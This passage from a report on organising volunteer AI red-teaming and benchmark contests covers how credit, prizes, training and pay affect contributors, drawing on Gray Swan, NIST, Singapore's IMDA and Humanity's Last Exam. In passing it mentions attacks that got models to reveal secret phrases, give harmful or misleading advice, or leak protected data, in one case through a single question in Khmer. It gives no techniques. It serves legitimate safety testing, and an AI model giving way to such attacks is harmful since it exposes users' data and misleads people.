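Adding up the scores in a row would be a mistake because the conditions multiply, as in the worked example above. One very low score can make a form of credit nearly worthless, whatever the other scores are.

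Leaderboards are cheap to run and easy to understand, but they can reward persistence more than skill. At DEF CON in 2023, Cody Ho had two of the four winning scores. He had entered five times, according to *Defcon Contest Highlights AI Security*, while many people had queued for one turn. Persistence is useful in a tester, but an employer would want to know how many times he entered. An organiser can publish the number of attempts beside each score, or rank people on their best few results. The ranking should also give little credit for repeating an easy success, because otherwise people will repeat easy successes to raise their scores.

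Named findings are harder to compare, but they show more about how a person thinks. CSET's *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge* describes how the winner of the 2024 written-report challenge looked for gaps in the model card, the document in which developers describe what a model can do and how they tested it. The card's evaluations were broad, so the winner picked one advertised ability, giving advice, and set out to show that the model could mislead someone who needed legal help. An employer who reads this learns that the person can find a weak claim and choose a test that matters, which a score would not show. Testers lose this credit if they have signed a non-disclosure agreement, so organisers should say before the event what testers may publish and when.

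Co-authorship helps students and academics most, because their future employers read publication lists. It is much less useful when the author list is very long, as on the paper for Humanity's Last Exam, because a reader cannot tell from a name whether the person wrote one question or fifty. The organiser can fix this with little work by publishing a page for each contributor that lists their accepted questions, their reviews of other people's questions and the dates. If the questions must stay private, the page can give only the number of questions and their subjects, and the organiser can confirm details to an employer when the contributor asks.

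A certificate of attendance shows an employer little more than interest. Learn Prompting, a training company whose team runs the HackAPrompt red-teaming contests, offers a certificate that requires a practical exam. This certificate is a better signal if a fair number of people fail the exam, so the company should publish the pass rate. Gray Swan instead gives participants in its weekly challenges a public profile with verified results, and says the profile is not a certification (Gray Swan, 2025).

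Any of these will reveal less about a person if an AI system could have done the work. A contributor's written account of how they chose the test, followed by a short conversation about it, is probably harder to fake than a high count.

### What winning did for the winners

Stories like Joey Melo's attract people to contests. In March 2025 he entered a challenge run by Pangea, an AI security company, in which players tried to make a chatbot reveal secret phrases. More than 1,000 people took part, and 86 reached the last of three stages. Melo had the top score in every stage, according to Pangea's *An Ethical Hacker's Mindset Leads to Victory*. By August, Pangea had hired him to attack AI models full time, according to IT Brew's *Cybersecurity tester Joey Melo wants to break your AI with a prompt* (2025).

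Melo was already a professional ethical hacker, someone companies pay to break into their systems so they can fix the weaknesses. He might well have found a similar job without the contest. Pangea probably learned from his win that his skill carried over to language models, which his CV could not show, but nobody can say how much difference this made.

A contest can do more for someone with no such background. Yanni, an executive at Learn Prompting, gives the example of Valen Tagliabue, who won the first HackAPrompt with a background in psychology and biology. Learn Prompting now describes him as an AI researcher and lists him among the experts on its course. An employer could not have guessed from his degree that he was good at red-teaming, so they would have learned more from his win. This fits the GitHub study, in which people heading for the most prestigious employers showed no extra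 activity.

Organisers choose these stories to attract entrants. In *Win $500K in Prizes in an AI Safety Competition*, Schulhoff says that many earlier winners went on to jobs with leading AI security companies, and invites readers to join the waiting list for the next contest. He doesn't say what happened to everyone else, and he probably doesn't know.

By mid-2025, Gray Swan had hired roughly one in every 470 of its members through its contests. Croft, in *AI Red Teaming*, counted four full-time staff, nine contractors and one intern hired this way, and Gray Swan's *Break AI. Win Prizes. Get Discovered* gave the number of members at about that time as more than 6,600. Many members presumably didn't want a job, and others may have found work elsewhere, so a serious candidate's odds were better than this, though still long. Competition has grown since then, with Gray Swan's *Test Safety at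 Scale* giving a figure of over 23,000 people. According to Gray Swan's *Latest News*, the company announced a $300,000 challenge in October 2026 to find new red-teamers. Employers are clearly watching these contests, but volunteers should not expect to get a job through them.

Comparing people who barely won with people who barely lost gives a fairer estimate. *Estimating Career Benefits from Online Community Leadership* does this for elections of volunteer moderators on Stack Exchange, the group of question-and-answer sites that includes Stack Overflow. Winning raised the chance of changing jobs within two years by 4.7 to 12.3 percentage points, depending on the method. A job change is not always an improvement, but the study also links being a moderator to higher pay.

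A contest organiser could follow the same approach by asking the ten lowest-placed prizewinners and the ten people who just missed a prize what work they were doing a year later. Twenty people are too few for a firm answer, but the organiser could combine results from several contests and give newcomers better evidence of how a prize affects later work than a winner's story would.

### When contributors get the job they wanted

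If people volunteer partly to get hired, some of them will stop once they are. Still, in the 2014 draft by Xu and colleagues, Stack Overflow users who changed jobs kept up about three-quarters of their reputation-earning activity. That figure may be too high, because the draft included only people who were active both before and after the change, which left out anyone who quit altogether.

An organiser can plan for these departures by keeping each piece of work short. The five-week projects at Inspect Evals, for example, are much easier to finish before a new job starts than an open-ended commitment to maintain a test. The organiser can also require a page of handover notes for every task, and should say so at the start. Holding back credit to keep people longer would be a bad idea, because it makes the credit less useful to the people who came for it, and they will warn others.

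Some people who leave would accept a smaller role. A person with a new job may have no time to write tests but could review one a month, with a public title such as "reviewer for medical questions". Reputation will probably matter less to them by then, so the organiser should also tell them who uses the tests. The organiser could also ask the new employer to let them spend a few work hours on the project. Lerner and Tirole found that many newer Apache contributors worked on it as part of their regular jobs, and an employer that uses a test has a reason to keep it working.

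Contributors may also leave because a project has lost its audience. Lerner and Tirole give the example of XEmacs, an open-source project that many developers seem to have abandoned after its popularity first dipped. Benchmarks are especially vulnerable because researchers lose interest once the leading models answer nearly everything correctly. An organiser can run successive editions under one name and keep a single public record of each person's work across all of them. Contributors to later editions then still benefit from the attention the first received, and the organiser has a reason to write to all past contributors when a new edition opens.

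### Work that nobody sees

Signalling draws people towards work that impresses other experts. Lerner and Tirole therefore expected open-source projects to be short of documentation, user support, easy interfaces and backward compatibility. Documentation, for example, is usually needed by beginners, who aren't in a position to offer its writers jobs. Supporters of the programming language Perl tried to set up an institute partly to get such work done, but it failed, perhaps because of the personalities involved. In AI testing, the equivalent work includes checking answer keys, updating a test when a model's software changes, and sorting duplicate reports.

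A general list of thanks helps a little. Apache's website credits everyone who contributes, even people who only point out a problem. This is fair and may well encourage them to come back, but an employer can't tell from such a list who is good. An organiser can thank everyone and keep titles for people who have done a lot of upkeep well. The Stack Exchange elections suggest that such titles can be valuable, since moderating is largely upkeep and the elected moderators' careers advanced faster. Part of that value may come from the election itself, so a title given to anyone who asks will probably be worth less.

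Some maintenance work takes considerable skill but goes unnoticed because nobody writes it up. A volunteer may spend a week discovering that a model's published score was wrong because of errors in the answer key, yet get no credit if the only record is a line in the code history. The organiser could publish the discovery as a finding under the volunteer's name, with a short explanation of how they traced the fault and how much the scores changed. This would show at least as much about the volunteer's ability as contributing a new test would.

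Work that gives people little chance to show talent, such as answering the same beginner's question for the twentieth time, needs a different approach. The organiser can tie it to something people want, for example by listing a new test under its author's name only when the instructions are complete. People can also take turns, as ten to twenty of Perl's most active programmers did to manage the project. This limits how much dull work falls on any one person, and a month as "release manager" is short enough for most people to agree to.

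Volunteers will still leave some of the work undone, and somebody then has to pay to have it done. The company built around Sendmail, a free program that once handled most of the world's email, employed two engineers to work almost full time on the free version. A volunteer project without such a sponsor may have to maintain fewer tests, as Inspect Evals decided to do.

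## Teaching newcomers and bringing them back

Volunteers usually receive credit after the work, but they can benefit from learning while they do it. A project with no money can offer this as long as somebody has time to teach. A person who has mastered a task learns little from repeating it, though, so an organiser who attracts people by teaching them has to offer harder work and more responsibility later, or keep finding new people.

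### How long learning lasts

The open-source survey by Gerosa and colleagues supports part of this. Of the 63 people with three years' experience or less, 24 said in their own words that they continued in order to learn, up from 15 who had started for that reason. Only 5 of the 65 people with fifteen years or more said they continued in order to learn, but only 7 had started for that reason, so the difference between the groups may not mean that the motive fades over a career. The survey also missed anyone who had learned all they wanted and quit. Learning seems to motivate people well for their first few years in open source, but how much the motive fades after that is less clear.

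Volunteers may run out of things to learn faster in testing, because a contest has a fixed list of tasks while a large program keeps producing new kinds of problem. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) analyses a ten-day red-teaming contest with 11 challenges. HackerOne, a bug-bounty company, and Hack The Box, which runs security training, organised it in September 2025. Among the 217 people who solved at least one challenge, the median number solved was 10. Half of them had their first success within about 20 minutes of opening a challenge. By the end, 72 people had completed all 11 challenges and had no new tasks left to try.

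Others got stuck. Of the 93 who solved fewer than ten challenges, 46 tried the final one and only 1 succeeded. The jump in difficulty was large, since 133 people solved the second-hardest challenge and 74 solved the hardest. A challenge of in-between difficulty, or a hint after several failed attempts, might have kept more of them learning.

The remaining 287 registrants solved nothing. Some presumably never opened a challenge and others tried and failed, but the published count combines the two groups. Organisers should record first attempts separately so that they can remind people who forgot about the contest and offer an easier first task to those who tried and failed.

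### Joining at the edge of a group

*Situated Learning* (1991), by Jean Lave and Etienne Wenger, is a well-known account in sociology and anthropology of how newcomers become experts without going to classes. They start at the edge of a working group, doing small but real parts of its work close to experienced members, and move toward the center by taking on larger parts as they improve. Their early mistakes do little harm, and the group accepts that they have a right to be there.

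Lave and Wenger's examples include apprentice tailors in Liberia, who began with the finishing work, such as sewing on buttons and hemming cuffs. Later they sewed the pieces together, and they learned to cut the cloth last, since a bad cut ruins it. Working backwards showed them what a good garment looked like before they had to make one. Apprentice butchers in American supermarkets had a harder time learning. In one shop they worked at the wrapping machine, in a different room from the experienced meat cutters, so they did useful work all day without seeing the skill they had come to learn.

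Labelling a thousand chatbot answers alone is much like working at the wrapping machine. Checking an answer key beside the person who wrote it is closer to hemming a cuff. An organiser could arrange the work of a testing project in roughly this order:

| Task | What the volunteer learns | What a mistake costs |
|---|---|---|
| Rerun a finished test and report any difference | How the test works | Almost nothing |
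| Confirm another person's report of a flaw | What a good report looks like | Little, if a second person also checks |
| Write one question or test with a partner | How to design a test | A few hours of a reviewer's time |
| Review other people's work | How to judge a test and explain the judgement | A good contribution lost, and perhaps its author too |
| Help to choose what the next round covers | How to run a project | A whole round on the wrong subject |

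Lave and Wenger's account is based on descriptions of five groups and doesn't estimate how many newcomers an organiser could expect to keep. Volunteers can also leave more easily than apprentices. Research on open source is more helpful on both points. Zhou and Mockus (2012), in *What Make Long Term Contributors*, followed newcomers to two large projects, Mozilla and GNOME. Newcomers had more than twice the odds of becoming long-term contributors if they reported a fault and saw it fixed, or if they began by commenting on other people's reports instead of filing a new one. The odds were lower where newcomers got little attention from their peers and where the project was very popular.

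Part of this is probably a selection effect. Committed people write better reports, and maintainers are more likely to act on a good report, so fixing every fault newcomers report would not double the number who stay. But a quick reply takes little effort, and a volunteer who never gets one can't tell whether the report was any good.

Newcomers also give up for more ordinary reasons. *Social Barriers Faced by Newcomers Placing Their First Contribution in Open Source Software Projects* (Steinmacher, Conte and colleagues, 2015) identifies 58 barriers, 13 of them social. The barriers include rude or missing replies, trouble finding a mentor, out-of-date instructions and difficulty getting the software to run. An organiser can deal with several of these by naming one person to answer beginners, keeping a short list of suitable tasks and watching a newcomer try to follow the instructions.

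### Gray Swan Arena

Gray Swan, an AI security company, has made the best-documented attempt to keep a large group of red-teamers active. It held its first contest in September 2024, with 25 models and 631 participants. On 28 October, it opened the Arena, a permanent testing platform, so that people could continue red-teaming (Gray Swan, 2024).

Beginners did well at that stage. The systems were mostly chatbots, and *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reports that contestants could break every company's models, usually within about a day. The top performer on the original Arena was a lawyer from Melbourne with a talent for persuading models to break their rules. The group grew to about 15,000 people on Discord, a chat service.

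The work then became harder. AI companies made their models more robust and increasingly released agents, which browse the web and take actions for a user. In the month-long contest on agents in spring 2025, participants made 1.8 million attempts and Gray Swan counted 62,000 successes, or about one in 29. Setting up a test of an agent also takes more technical knowledge than typing to a chatbot. Matt Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive, told Kahn in October 2026 that fewer people were now both able and willing to do it. The Discord group had not fallen below 15,000, but he said it "definitely would be shrinking" without a lot of work by his staff.

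The main problem in this case was that getting started had become too hard for beginners, more than that experts were bored. A newcomer in 2026 might fail for a week and learn only that the models were good, whereas one in 2024 could succeed on the first evening and learn from there.

Gray Swan first responded in June 2025 with a free challenge every Wednesday. In *Proving Ground*, McDermott promised a permanent library of past challenges, so that people who missed a week could still practise, and invited writers, lawyers and students with no background in the field. This offered practice more than teaching. The Arena went further when it relaunched in October 2026. Kahn reports that it has beginner challenges between the major contests, training certificates, and a way for top performers to join the company's tests for clients. Fredrikson described it as a "more gradual almost educational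 path".

This is close to what Lave and Wenger would recommend, since beginners have something to do all year and the best of them move on to real testing. There is little evidence yet that it works. The relaunch is only weeks old, and the claim that the group would otherwise be shrinking comes from the head of a company that sells access to the group. Fredrikson also thinks a non-technical undergraduate could become fairly competent without years of experience. He may well be right, but his company needs recruits and so has an interest in making that claim.

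The Discord figure also doesn't measure activity. People can stop testing without leaving the chat group, so membership may hold steady for years after most members have lost interest. Gray Swan's figure for potential clients, over 23,000 people, doesn't show how many are active either. In the HackerOne contest, only 43% of registrants solved even one challenge, even though they had signed up for a specific ten-day event. A better measure would be the number of people who submitted something valid this month, and the share of them who had also done so the month before.

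Moving testers from the public contests into real testing may also leave beginners with fewer people to learn from, because some of Gray Swan's work for AI companies is private and covered by non-disclosure agreements. Gray Swan could ask everyone it promotes to spend an hour or two a month commenting on beginners' attempts at the public challenges.

### What two government exercises left behind

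Public bodies have mostly run single events. In September and October 2024, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency, ran an online pilot with Humane Intelligence. Any US resident aged 18 or over could enrol, and 457 did, according to *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025). Participants tried to make a meal planner give harmful advice, a travel adviser get facts wrong, and a film and television guide give away plots.

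Humane Intelligence then drew a team from the 30 highest scorers for an in-person event at a security conference in Arlington, Virginia. The team tested products from four companies and also had to judge whether a government list of AI risks was a useful guide for testers. Judging the list let people who had followed the rules a few weeks earlier say whether the rules made sense, which few volunteer projects let newcomers do so soon.

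One of the 30 wrote about the event in *Red Teaming 2*, a post on a Williams College blog. It describes a tester with a humanities PhD who met people from NIST, the White House, Microsoft and Meta, and came away with unexpected insight into how hard it is to keep AI systems safe. A later post, *unofficial publication* (2025), adds that the team's report was never published, although *Wired* eventually ran a story about it. The team had found 139 new ways to get round the systems' safeguards, and officials reportedly withheld the results for political reasons, according to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*. The testers lost a public record of their work that they could have shown to an employer, though they kept the knowledge and contacts they had gained.

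The other 427 or so got less. One online tester in NIST's ARIA programme received a message of congratulations for being "a leader in the ARIA competition". The tester's account, *ARIA AI “Red Team” Challenge*, suggests that some teaching would have been more useful. When a model gave better answers in a second session, the tester concluded that it had been learning from the first. A simpler explanation is that models often answer the same question differently. The tester also counted it as a success when another model froze mid-sentence. This is one person's blog, but a paragraph of feedback could have corrected both ideas.

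NIST was also not very clear about who would get the data. In its *Evaluation Plan*, NIST promised it to the "participant community", and a definition elsewhere in its documents limits "participants" to teams that submit an application to be tested. But the *ARIA Orientation Slides Red Teamers* use the same word for the testers, so a volunteer could easily have expected to see the results and then heard nothing. An organiser should state in the invitation what each tester will receive, and when.

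The pilot was more useful to other organisers. The official report by Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, published in November 2025, describes the procedure for testing seven applications from five organisations. In September 2026, NIST followed it with a manual for planning similar evaluations.

Singapore did more to prepare its participants before testing began. In November 2024, its Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) brought together 54 experts on language and culture from nine Asian countries to look for bias in four models. In online workshops beforehand, they helped decide which kinds of bias mattered most in their countries. Most were not red-teaming experts, but they contributed their cultural knowledge from the start while learning to red-team.

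Each country sent five testers and one annotator, who judged whether the answers the testers flagged were really harmful. The University of Tokyo's *Event Report* (2024) describes three and a half hours of training the day before, including an hour on annotation, and then four hours of testing. Afterwards the teams spent two hours telling each other what had worked and what their countries should do next. Those sessions cost almost nothing to run and let everyone learn from nine teams' experience. The testers broadly agreed that future events should invite students and volunteers with more time for careful work. Many also found the testing platform buggy, which must have used up some of the four hours.

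A further 308 people took part online in December, according to IMDA's *Stress-testing AI* (2025). The exercise produced a written method, a list of each country's three main concerns and data for building benchmarks (IMDA, *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Executive Summary*). The list is valuable because participants can point to a decision they made that others can use.

It also left a network of partner institutes. Seven of the nine from 2024 were involved again when Singapore repeated the exercise in 2026, with over 80 participants from 14 countries. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026) lists the institutes but does not give the number of individuals who came back. An institute can maintain a connection when its staff change, and can approach suitable people whom a distant organiser would not find. Working through institutes may be the easiest way to sustain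 an event held only every year or two.

The 2026 exercise tested whether applications leaked private data, instead of looking for prejudice. A new subject gives returning testers something to learn but makes less use of what they already know. An expert on caste prejudice, for example, has no particular advantage in finding data leaks. A new subject matters less for annotators, who need two languages, training and consistent judgement. IMDA found checking slow and laborious, so experienced testers who want a change would be useful as annotators.

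### Who comes back

Most people who contribute to volunteer science projects do not come back. *Crowd Science User Contribution Patterns and Their Implications* (Sauermann and Franzoni, 2015) studied seven projects on Zooniverse, a website where volunteers classify images and other data for researchers. About 100,000 people contributed in the projects' first 180 days. Roughly three-quarters of them took part on only one day, while the most active tenth did nearly 80% of the work. Activity tended to decline after launch, with brief jumps when a project got publicity.

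Suppose a testing project had the same pattern, with 200 volunteers submitting 1,000 usable items. The 20 most active would submit 800 of them, or 40 each, and the other 180 would submit about one each. Losing one of the 20 would remove as much work as losing 36 of the others. A project could therefore bring back half its volunteers every round and still lose most of its usable work if the most active didn't return. The organiser should calculate both the share of last round's volunteers who returned and the share of last round's usable items that those people submitted.

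Sauermann and Franzoni also found that the top contributors worked faster than others, and that they gained this speed over several sessions rather than starting with it. This suggests that they had learned, which gives organisers another reason to prefer experienced volunteers to new ones.

One-time contributors matter more in red-teaming than in classifying galaxies. A regular's later reports may describe the same weakness again, while a one-time contributor may know something that none of the regulars do. According to IMDA, participants in Singapore's 2026 exercise needed over an hour to get protected data out of an application in English, but only one simple question in Khmer. A Khmer speaker who comes once could contribute more than another regular who works in English, so a project that needs many languages should keep recruiting widely even if few of the recruits return.

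Experiments on Wikipedia have tested whether a small award brings people back. Editors there can give each other a "barnstar", a picture of a star with a note of thanks. Restivo and van de Rijt (2012), in *Experimental Study of Informal Rewards in Peer Production*, gave barnstars to a random half of 200 editors from the most productive 1%. Over the next 90 days, that half did 60% more work than the other half. They were also six times as likely to receive further barnstars from others.

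In *Fostering Public Good Contributions with Symbolic Awards*, Gallus (2017) tested an award for newcomers on about 4,000 new editors of the German-language Wikipedia. A random selection of them received the award, which had no money attached. The award raised the share who were still active in the following month by about 20%, and some effect lasted for a year. The editors used pseudonyms and had only just joined, so hardly any of them could have hoped the award would help them find a job.

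In a later experiment, however, *No Praise without Effort* (2014), Restivo and van de Rijt gave barnstars to editors at several levels of activity, and only the most active did more work afterwards. Less active editors who received an award were less likely to stay than those who didn't. Perhaps an unexpected prize for a few edits seemed undeserved, or made people feel they had done their share. Gallus's award was explicitly for newcomers, so it may have felt more like a welcome.

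The results for beginners therefore conflict, although Jiang's experiment with anonymous votes on Stack Overflow also found the largest effect among people with little or moderate experience. An organiser can reduce the risk by thanking a newcomer for something specific, such as a question that three models got wrong, and by suggesting what to try next. A general award for participation looks less promising. Top contributors do most of the work and seem to respond well to awards, so an organiser can safely start by giving awards to them.

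### Who looks after shared test code

Shared test code depends on even fewer people. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group that started as a chat server for volunteers, maintains the Language Model Evaluation Harness, a free program that runs many benchmarks in the same way. Leo Gao led its early development and later went to work at OpenAI. The program survived because others took over, including some EleutherAI staff. Its recommended citation lists both early contributors and current maintainers, so people keep their credit after they leave.

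Avelino, Constantinou and colleagues (2019) examined 1,932 popular GitHub projects in *On the Abandonment and Survival of Open Source Projects*. Of these, 315 had lost all their main developers, and only 128 of those (41%) survived by finding new ones. The new developers mostly stepped in because they used the software themselves. Lack of time and difficulty getting permission to change the code held them back.

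This suggests two easy precautions for test code. The maintainer can keep a list of the companies and researchers who use each test, since a future maintainer will probably come from this group. The maintainer can also give a second person permission to change the code while everything is going well, because a maintainer who has already started a new job may not answer emails about passwords.

Inspect Evals has been harder for beginners since it stopped accepting code for new tests. Newcomers used to add a test with a partner and a reviewer to learn from, and now they have to publish and maintain it alone. A test with one owner also tends to disappear when that owner gets busy. The maintainers could reduce both problems by promising, for example, to consider anyone who has sent in three good fault reports for approval as a contributor to the library's own code.

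### What a higher return rate is worth

A short sum shows how recruiting and keeping people compare. Suppose that *R* new people join in every round and a share *r* of each round's contributors takes part in the next. If *A* people are active now, the next round will have *R* + *rA*. The number stops changing when *A* = *R* + *rA*, which gives

**active contributors = R / (1 − r).**

| New people per round | Return rate | Active contributors |
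|---|---|---|
| 200 | 30% | 286 |
| 200 | 36% | 313 |
| 200 | 50% | 400 |
| 280 | 30% | 400 |

Raising the return rate from 30% to 50% has the same effect as recruiting 80 more people for every round, but no single measure is likely to produce so large an increase. The 36% row shows what would happen if an award raised everyone's return rate by a fifth, as Gallus's award did for newcomers' activity in the following month. This adds only 27 people, but that is still a good result for a few hours of writing thank-you notes.

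The gain also builds over several rounds. A project that starts with 286 people and raises its return rate to 50% will have 343 in the next round, then 371, then 386. Those three rounds take less than a month with weekly challenges but three years with an annual event, and the organisers may have left by then.

The formula treats everyone as equally likely to return, and the Zooniverse figures suggest that this is badly wrong. Suppose instead that 20% of first-timers come back, and that those who do then return 80% of the time. With 200 recruits per round, there would be 200 first-timers and 200 regulars, so the total is again 400 and the average return rate is again 50%. A first-timer who comes back will take part in five further rounds on average, because 1 / (1 − 0.8) = 5. Raising the first-timers' rate from 20% to 30% brings 20 more people back each round and lifts the total to 500. The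 weeks just after a person's first round are therefore a good time for feedback, thanks and an invitation to a slightly harder task.

Recruitment is unlikely to stay constant either. A project that has already reached most of the people interested in it will recruit fewer each round, while happy volunteers may bring friends. Some people skip a round and return later, and the formula counts them as lost and then as new recruits. The formula also doesn't measure how much anyone contributes, or how well.

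Reviewing is the other omission, and the one most likely to cause trouble. Going from 286 contributors to 400 adds 114 people. If each submits five items and an item takes ten minutes to check, each round needs another 95 hours of reviewing. At a return rate of 50%, however, 200 of the 400 have taken part before. Half an hour of reviewing from each would cover the extra work and give them something new to learn.

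## Setting prizes and bounties

Money can attract people to work they would not do for credit or teaching, such as checking answer keys week after week, but it can also discourage them. An organiser with a small budget therefore has to decide whether to pay, how much, and in what form.

| Arrangement | What the contributor can count on | What the organiser can count on | Where it fits best |
|---|---|---|---|
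| No payment | No money | No bill, but no claim on anyone's time | Short or enjoyable tasks, and causes people already support |
| Flat fee | The full amount | A known cost for a known amount of work | Dull or upsetting work, and rare skills |
| Prize contest | A chance of winning, often a small one | A known cost, but unknown results | Hard problems that nobody knows how to approach |
| Bug bounty | Payment for a valid finding that nobody else has reported | Paying only for results, but with no fixed total | Flaws that the organiser can check and somebody can fix |

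Published accounts of red-teaming often don't say what participants received. Feffer and colleagues list 12 of their 38 human exercises as offering money and 2 as offering something else. The other 24 are in neither group, perhaps because the organisers did not mention rewards. The two listed as offering something other than money were both part of NIST's work in 2024, the ARIA pilot and the event in Arlington.

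The amounts range from the $38 that Kim and colleagues gave students in South Korea to $2,000 for cybersecurity professionals who worked for ten hours. The students earned at most $19 an hour and the professionals $200. The gap probably reflects what each group could earn elsewhere, since the students' task, searching for insults about their own university, was no more pleasant. Feffer and colleagues did not test whether pay changed what people found, because their experiments used AI attackers.

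### How a small payment can do harm

Crowding out happens when an offer of payment makes people less willing to contribute for other reasons. *Pay Enough* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 1998) reports the best-known evidence, from two experiments in Israel. In one, 160 students took a 50-question quiz in which the score depended mostly on effort. Everyone got 60 shekels, about $17, for turning up. Three of the four groups also earned money for each correct answer, and the lowest rate was about 3 US cents.

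| Pay per correct answer | Average score | Students with fewer than 16 correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 28.4 | 6 of 40 |
| 0.1 shekels | 23.1 | 11 of 40 |
| 1 shekel | 34.7 | 0 of 40 |
| 3 shekels | 34.1 | 0 of 40 |

Students paid the lowest rate did worse than students who earned nothing extra, and much of the difference came from people who barely tried. Among students with at least 16 correct answers, those who earned nothing extra averaged 33.1 correct and those on the lowest rate averaged 30.7, a difference small enough that it could be due to chance.

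The other experiment was closer to volunteering. Pairs of high-school students went door to door collecting for charity, with 30 pairs at each level of pay. Unpaid pairs collected 239 shekels on average, pairs who would receive 1% of what they collected brought in 154, and pairs who would receive 10% brought in 219. Among the best collectors, the top ten unpaid pairs averaged 439 shekels and the top ten on 1% averaged 316.

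Neither result is very strong. If the small payment had no effect, gaps at least this large would turn up about 9% of the time in the quiz and 10% of the time in the collection, and researchers usually want less than 5%. The collectors at each level of pay also came from only two groups of students, so one keen group could explain part of the difference.

But people expect even a small payment to improve results. Gneezy and Rustichini asked 53 other students to act as employers, who would earn 1 shekel for each correct answer a quiz-taker gave. They could offer the quiz-taker 0.1 shekels of that or nothing. Of the 53, 46 chose to pay, and so probably paid for a worse result. An organiser who adds a token payment to a volunteer project may also be paying for worse results.

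Bénabou and Tirole (2006), in *Incentives and Prosocial Behavior*, explain such results by what an act shows about the person. If work is unpaid, taking part suggests that the person cares about it. Once there is a payment, the person may have come for the money. In a simplified version of their model, somebody takes part if

**concern for the cause + pay + value of looking generous − cost of looking greedy − cost of the work > 0.**

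Pay adds to the second term, but it can reduce the third and increase the fourth.

This example uses invented numbers and ignores the downside of looking greedy. Forty people care about AI safety, and each would value being known for it at $30. If observers are only 50% sure that a participant cares, that reputation is worth $15. For each of these people, the time the work takes is worth $27 more than the satisfaction it gives. Another 60 people want only money, of whom 20 would do the work for $5 and 40 would do it for $30.

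| Payment | Chance that a participant cares, if all 40 who care take part | Gain to each person who cares | Who takes part |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 30 + 0 − 27 = +$3 | 40 who care |
| $5 | 67% | 20 + 5 − 27 = −$2 | 20 who want money |
| $30 | 50% | 15 + 30 − 27 = +$18 | 40 who care and 40 who want money |

The $5 payment halves turnout and drives away everyone who cares. The $30 payment doubles turnout, but the people who care lose half of their reputation for caring.

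Bénabou and Tirole cite some evidence that appearances matter this much, from a study of postal voting in Switzerland. Postal voting made it easier to vote but hid who had voted. Turnout did not rise overall, and it fell in small communities. Keeping a payment secret might therefore reduce the harm but not remove it, because people also care about what they infer about themselves from their actions.

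Pay can also make a task look unpleasant or difficult. In Bénabou and Tirole's earlier model, from 2003, this happens because the employer knows more about the task than the worker does. A newcomer offered $50 for an hour of red-teaming might similarly suspect that the work is unpleasant. Bénabou and Tirole do not think this explains how people respond to rewards for giving blood or voting, where the person offering the reward has no such inside knowledge. The effect should matter more for first-time testers than for regulars, who already know what the work is like.

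Gneezy and Rustichini suggest a simpler explanation, which is that people who are offered money treat the task as a job and judge whether the pay is fair. A volunteer may happily spend five hours on a report for nothing, but if offered $10, they may notice that this is $2 an hour.

### What happens when open-source contributors are paid

Open-source software shows little sign of this problem. *Motivation and Contribution in Open Source Software* (Omidmand and Nosratabadi, 2026) combined results from 41 studies of open-source and similar projects. In open source, people who received money or wanted it put in more effort. The correlation was 0.32, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, and it was higher for actual pay than for hoped-for pay. People who received or wanted more money also reported slightly more enjoyment, whereas crowding out would predict less.

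Surveys and studies of single projects have had similar results. Omidmand and Nosratabadi cite research on Apache in which pay did not undermine developers' motivation. They also cite Lakhani and Wolf's finding that paid contributors work longer hours than unpaid ones.

All of this evidence compares different people at one time, so it cannot show what happens when a volunteer starts getting paid. Companies may hire the volunteers who enjoy the work most. Pay in open source also tends to mean a job, which gives a person whole days for the work, unlike a prize. Outside open source, the correlation between money and effort was only 0.05, though this figure comes from three groups of people. An organiser considering prizes should give it more weight than the 0.32.

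Donations to programmers are closer to what a volunteer project could afford. GitHub Sponsors, which started in 2019, lets users give money to individual developers. *GitHub Sponsors* (Shimada, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) compared 3,697 developers who had sponsors with 5,666 who had sought sponsors but had none. The sponsored developers were more active, but this may be because active developers attract sponsors. One developer in the accompanying survey wanted sponsors mainly as recognition, "since the monetary amounts are negligible". Earlier research found that code changes rose only briefly after donations to whole projects.

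Some evidence suggests that payment can reduce quality. *Who, What, Why and How?* (2021), another study of GitHub Sponsors, cites a comparison of paid and unpaid crowdsourcing tasks in which payment made people work faster but less well. In AI testing, reviewers have to spend extra time on hasty work.

The timing and terms of the payment probably help explain why a negligible donation would please a programmer when a few cents put off a student. In the psychology experiments that Gneezy and Rustichini review, rewards reduced people's interest in a task when the reward depended on performance and people knew about it beforehand, but fixed payments and unexpected rewards did not. A sponsor usually donates as thanks for work that already exists, without setting a price for the next piece.

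Paying volunteers for one round and then stopping may leave them less motivated than if they had never been paid. In 1971 the psychologist Edward Deci gave students puzzles in three sessions. He paid one group for solving them in the second session, then stopped. In the third, that group spent less time on the puzzles than students who had never been paid. Solving puzzles for one session is very different from volunteering for months, but an organiser who introduces payment should be fairly sure they can continue it.

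Crowding out is most likely when a payment is small, is made per item, and goes to people who would have done the work anyway. An organiser with $500 and 200 volunteers would do better to pay one person to clear the review backlog, or to refund what volunteers spend on model access, than to offer each volunteer $2.50. A grant that lets a maintainer take two months off other work should do much more good than harm, because it provides the time that volunteers lack.

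### What the prizes at Humanity's Last Exam bought

Humanity's Last Exam offered cash prizes for the best questions and co-authorship of the paper to anyone with an accepted question. The Center for AI Safety's *Submit Your Toughest Questions for Humanity's Last Exam* offered $5,000 for each of the top 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500, a total of $500,000. People with more accepted questions would appear higher in the list of authors. The organisers wanted contributors with at least five years in a technical job or training at PhD level, since undergraduates' questions had tended to be too easy for the models.

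*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) reports more than 70,000 attempts. Not all were finished submissions, because the website tested each question on several leading models and let people reword it and try again. The models failed to answer about 13,000 questions correctly, and these went to human reviewers. The public benchmark contains 2,500 questions.

| Divide the $500,000 by | Average |
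|---|---|
| 70,000 attempts | $7 |
| 13,000 questions sent to reviewers | $38 |
| 2,500 questions in the public benchmark | $200 |

The middle figure best estimates what a contributor could expect to earn from a question that beat the models. About one such question in 24 won a prize. If a good question took five hours to write, the average payout was less than $8 an hour, which is very little for someone with a doctorate. Nearly 1,000 people contributed questions for only 550 prizes, so at least about 450 of them won nothing.

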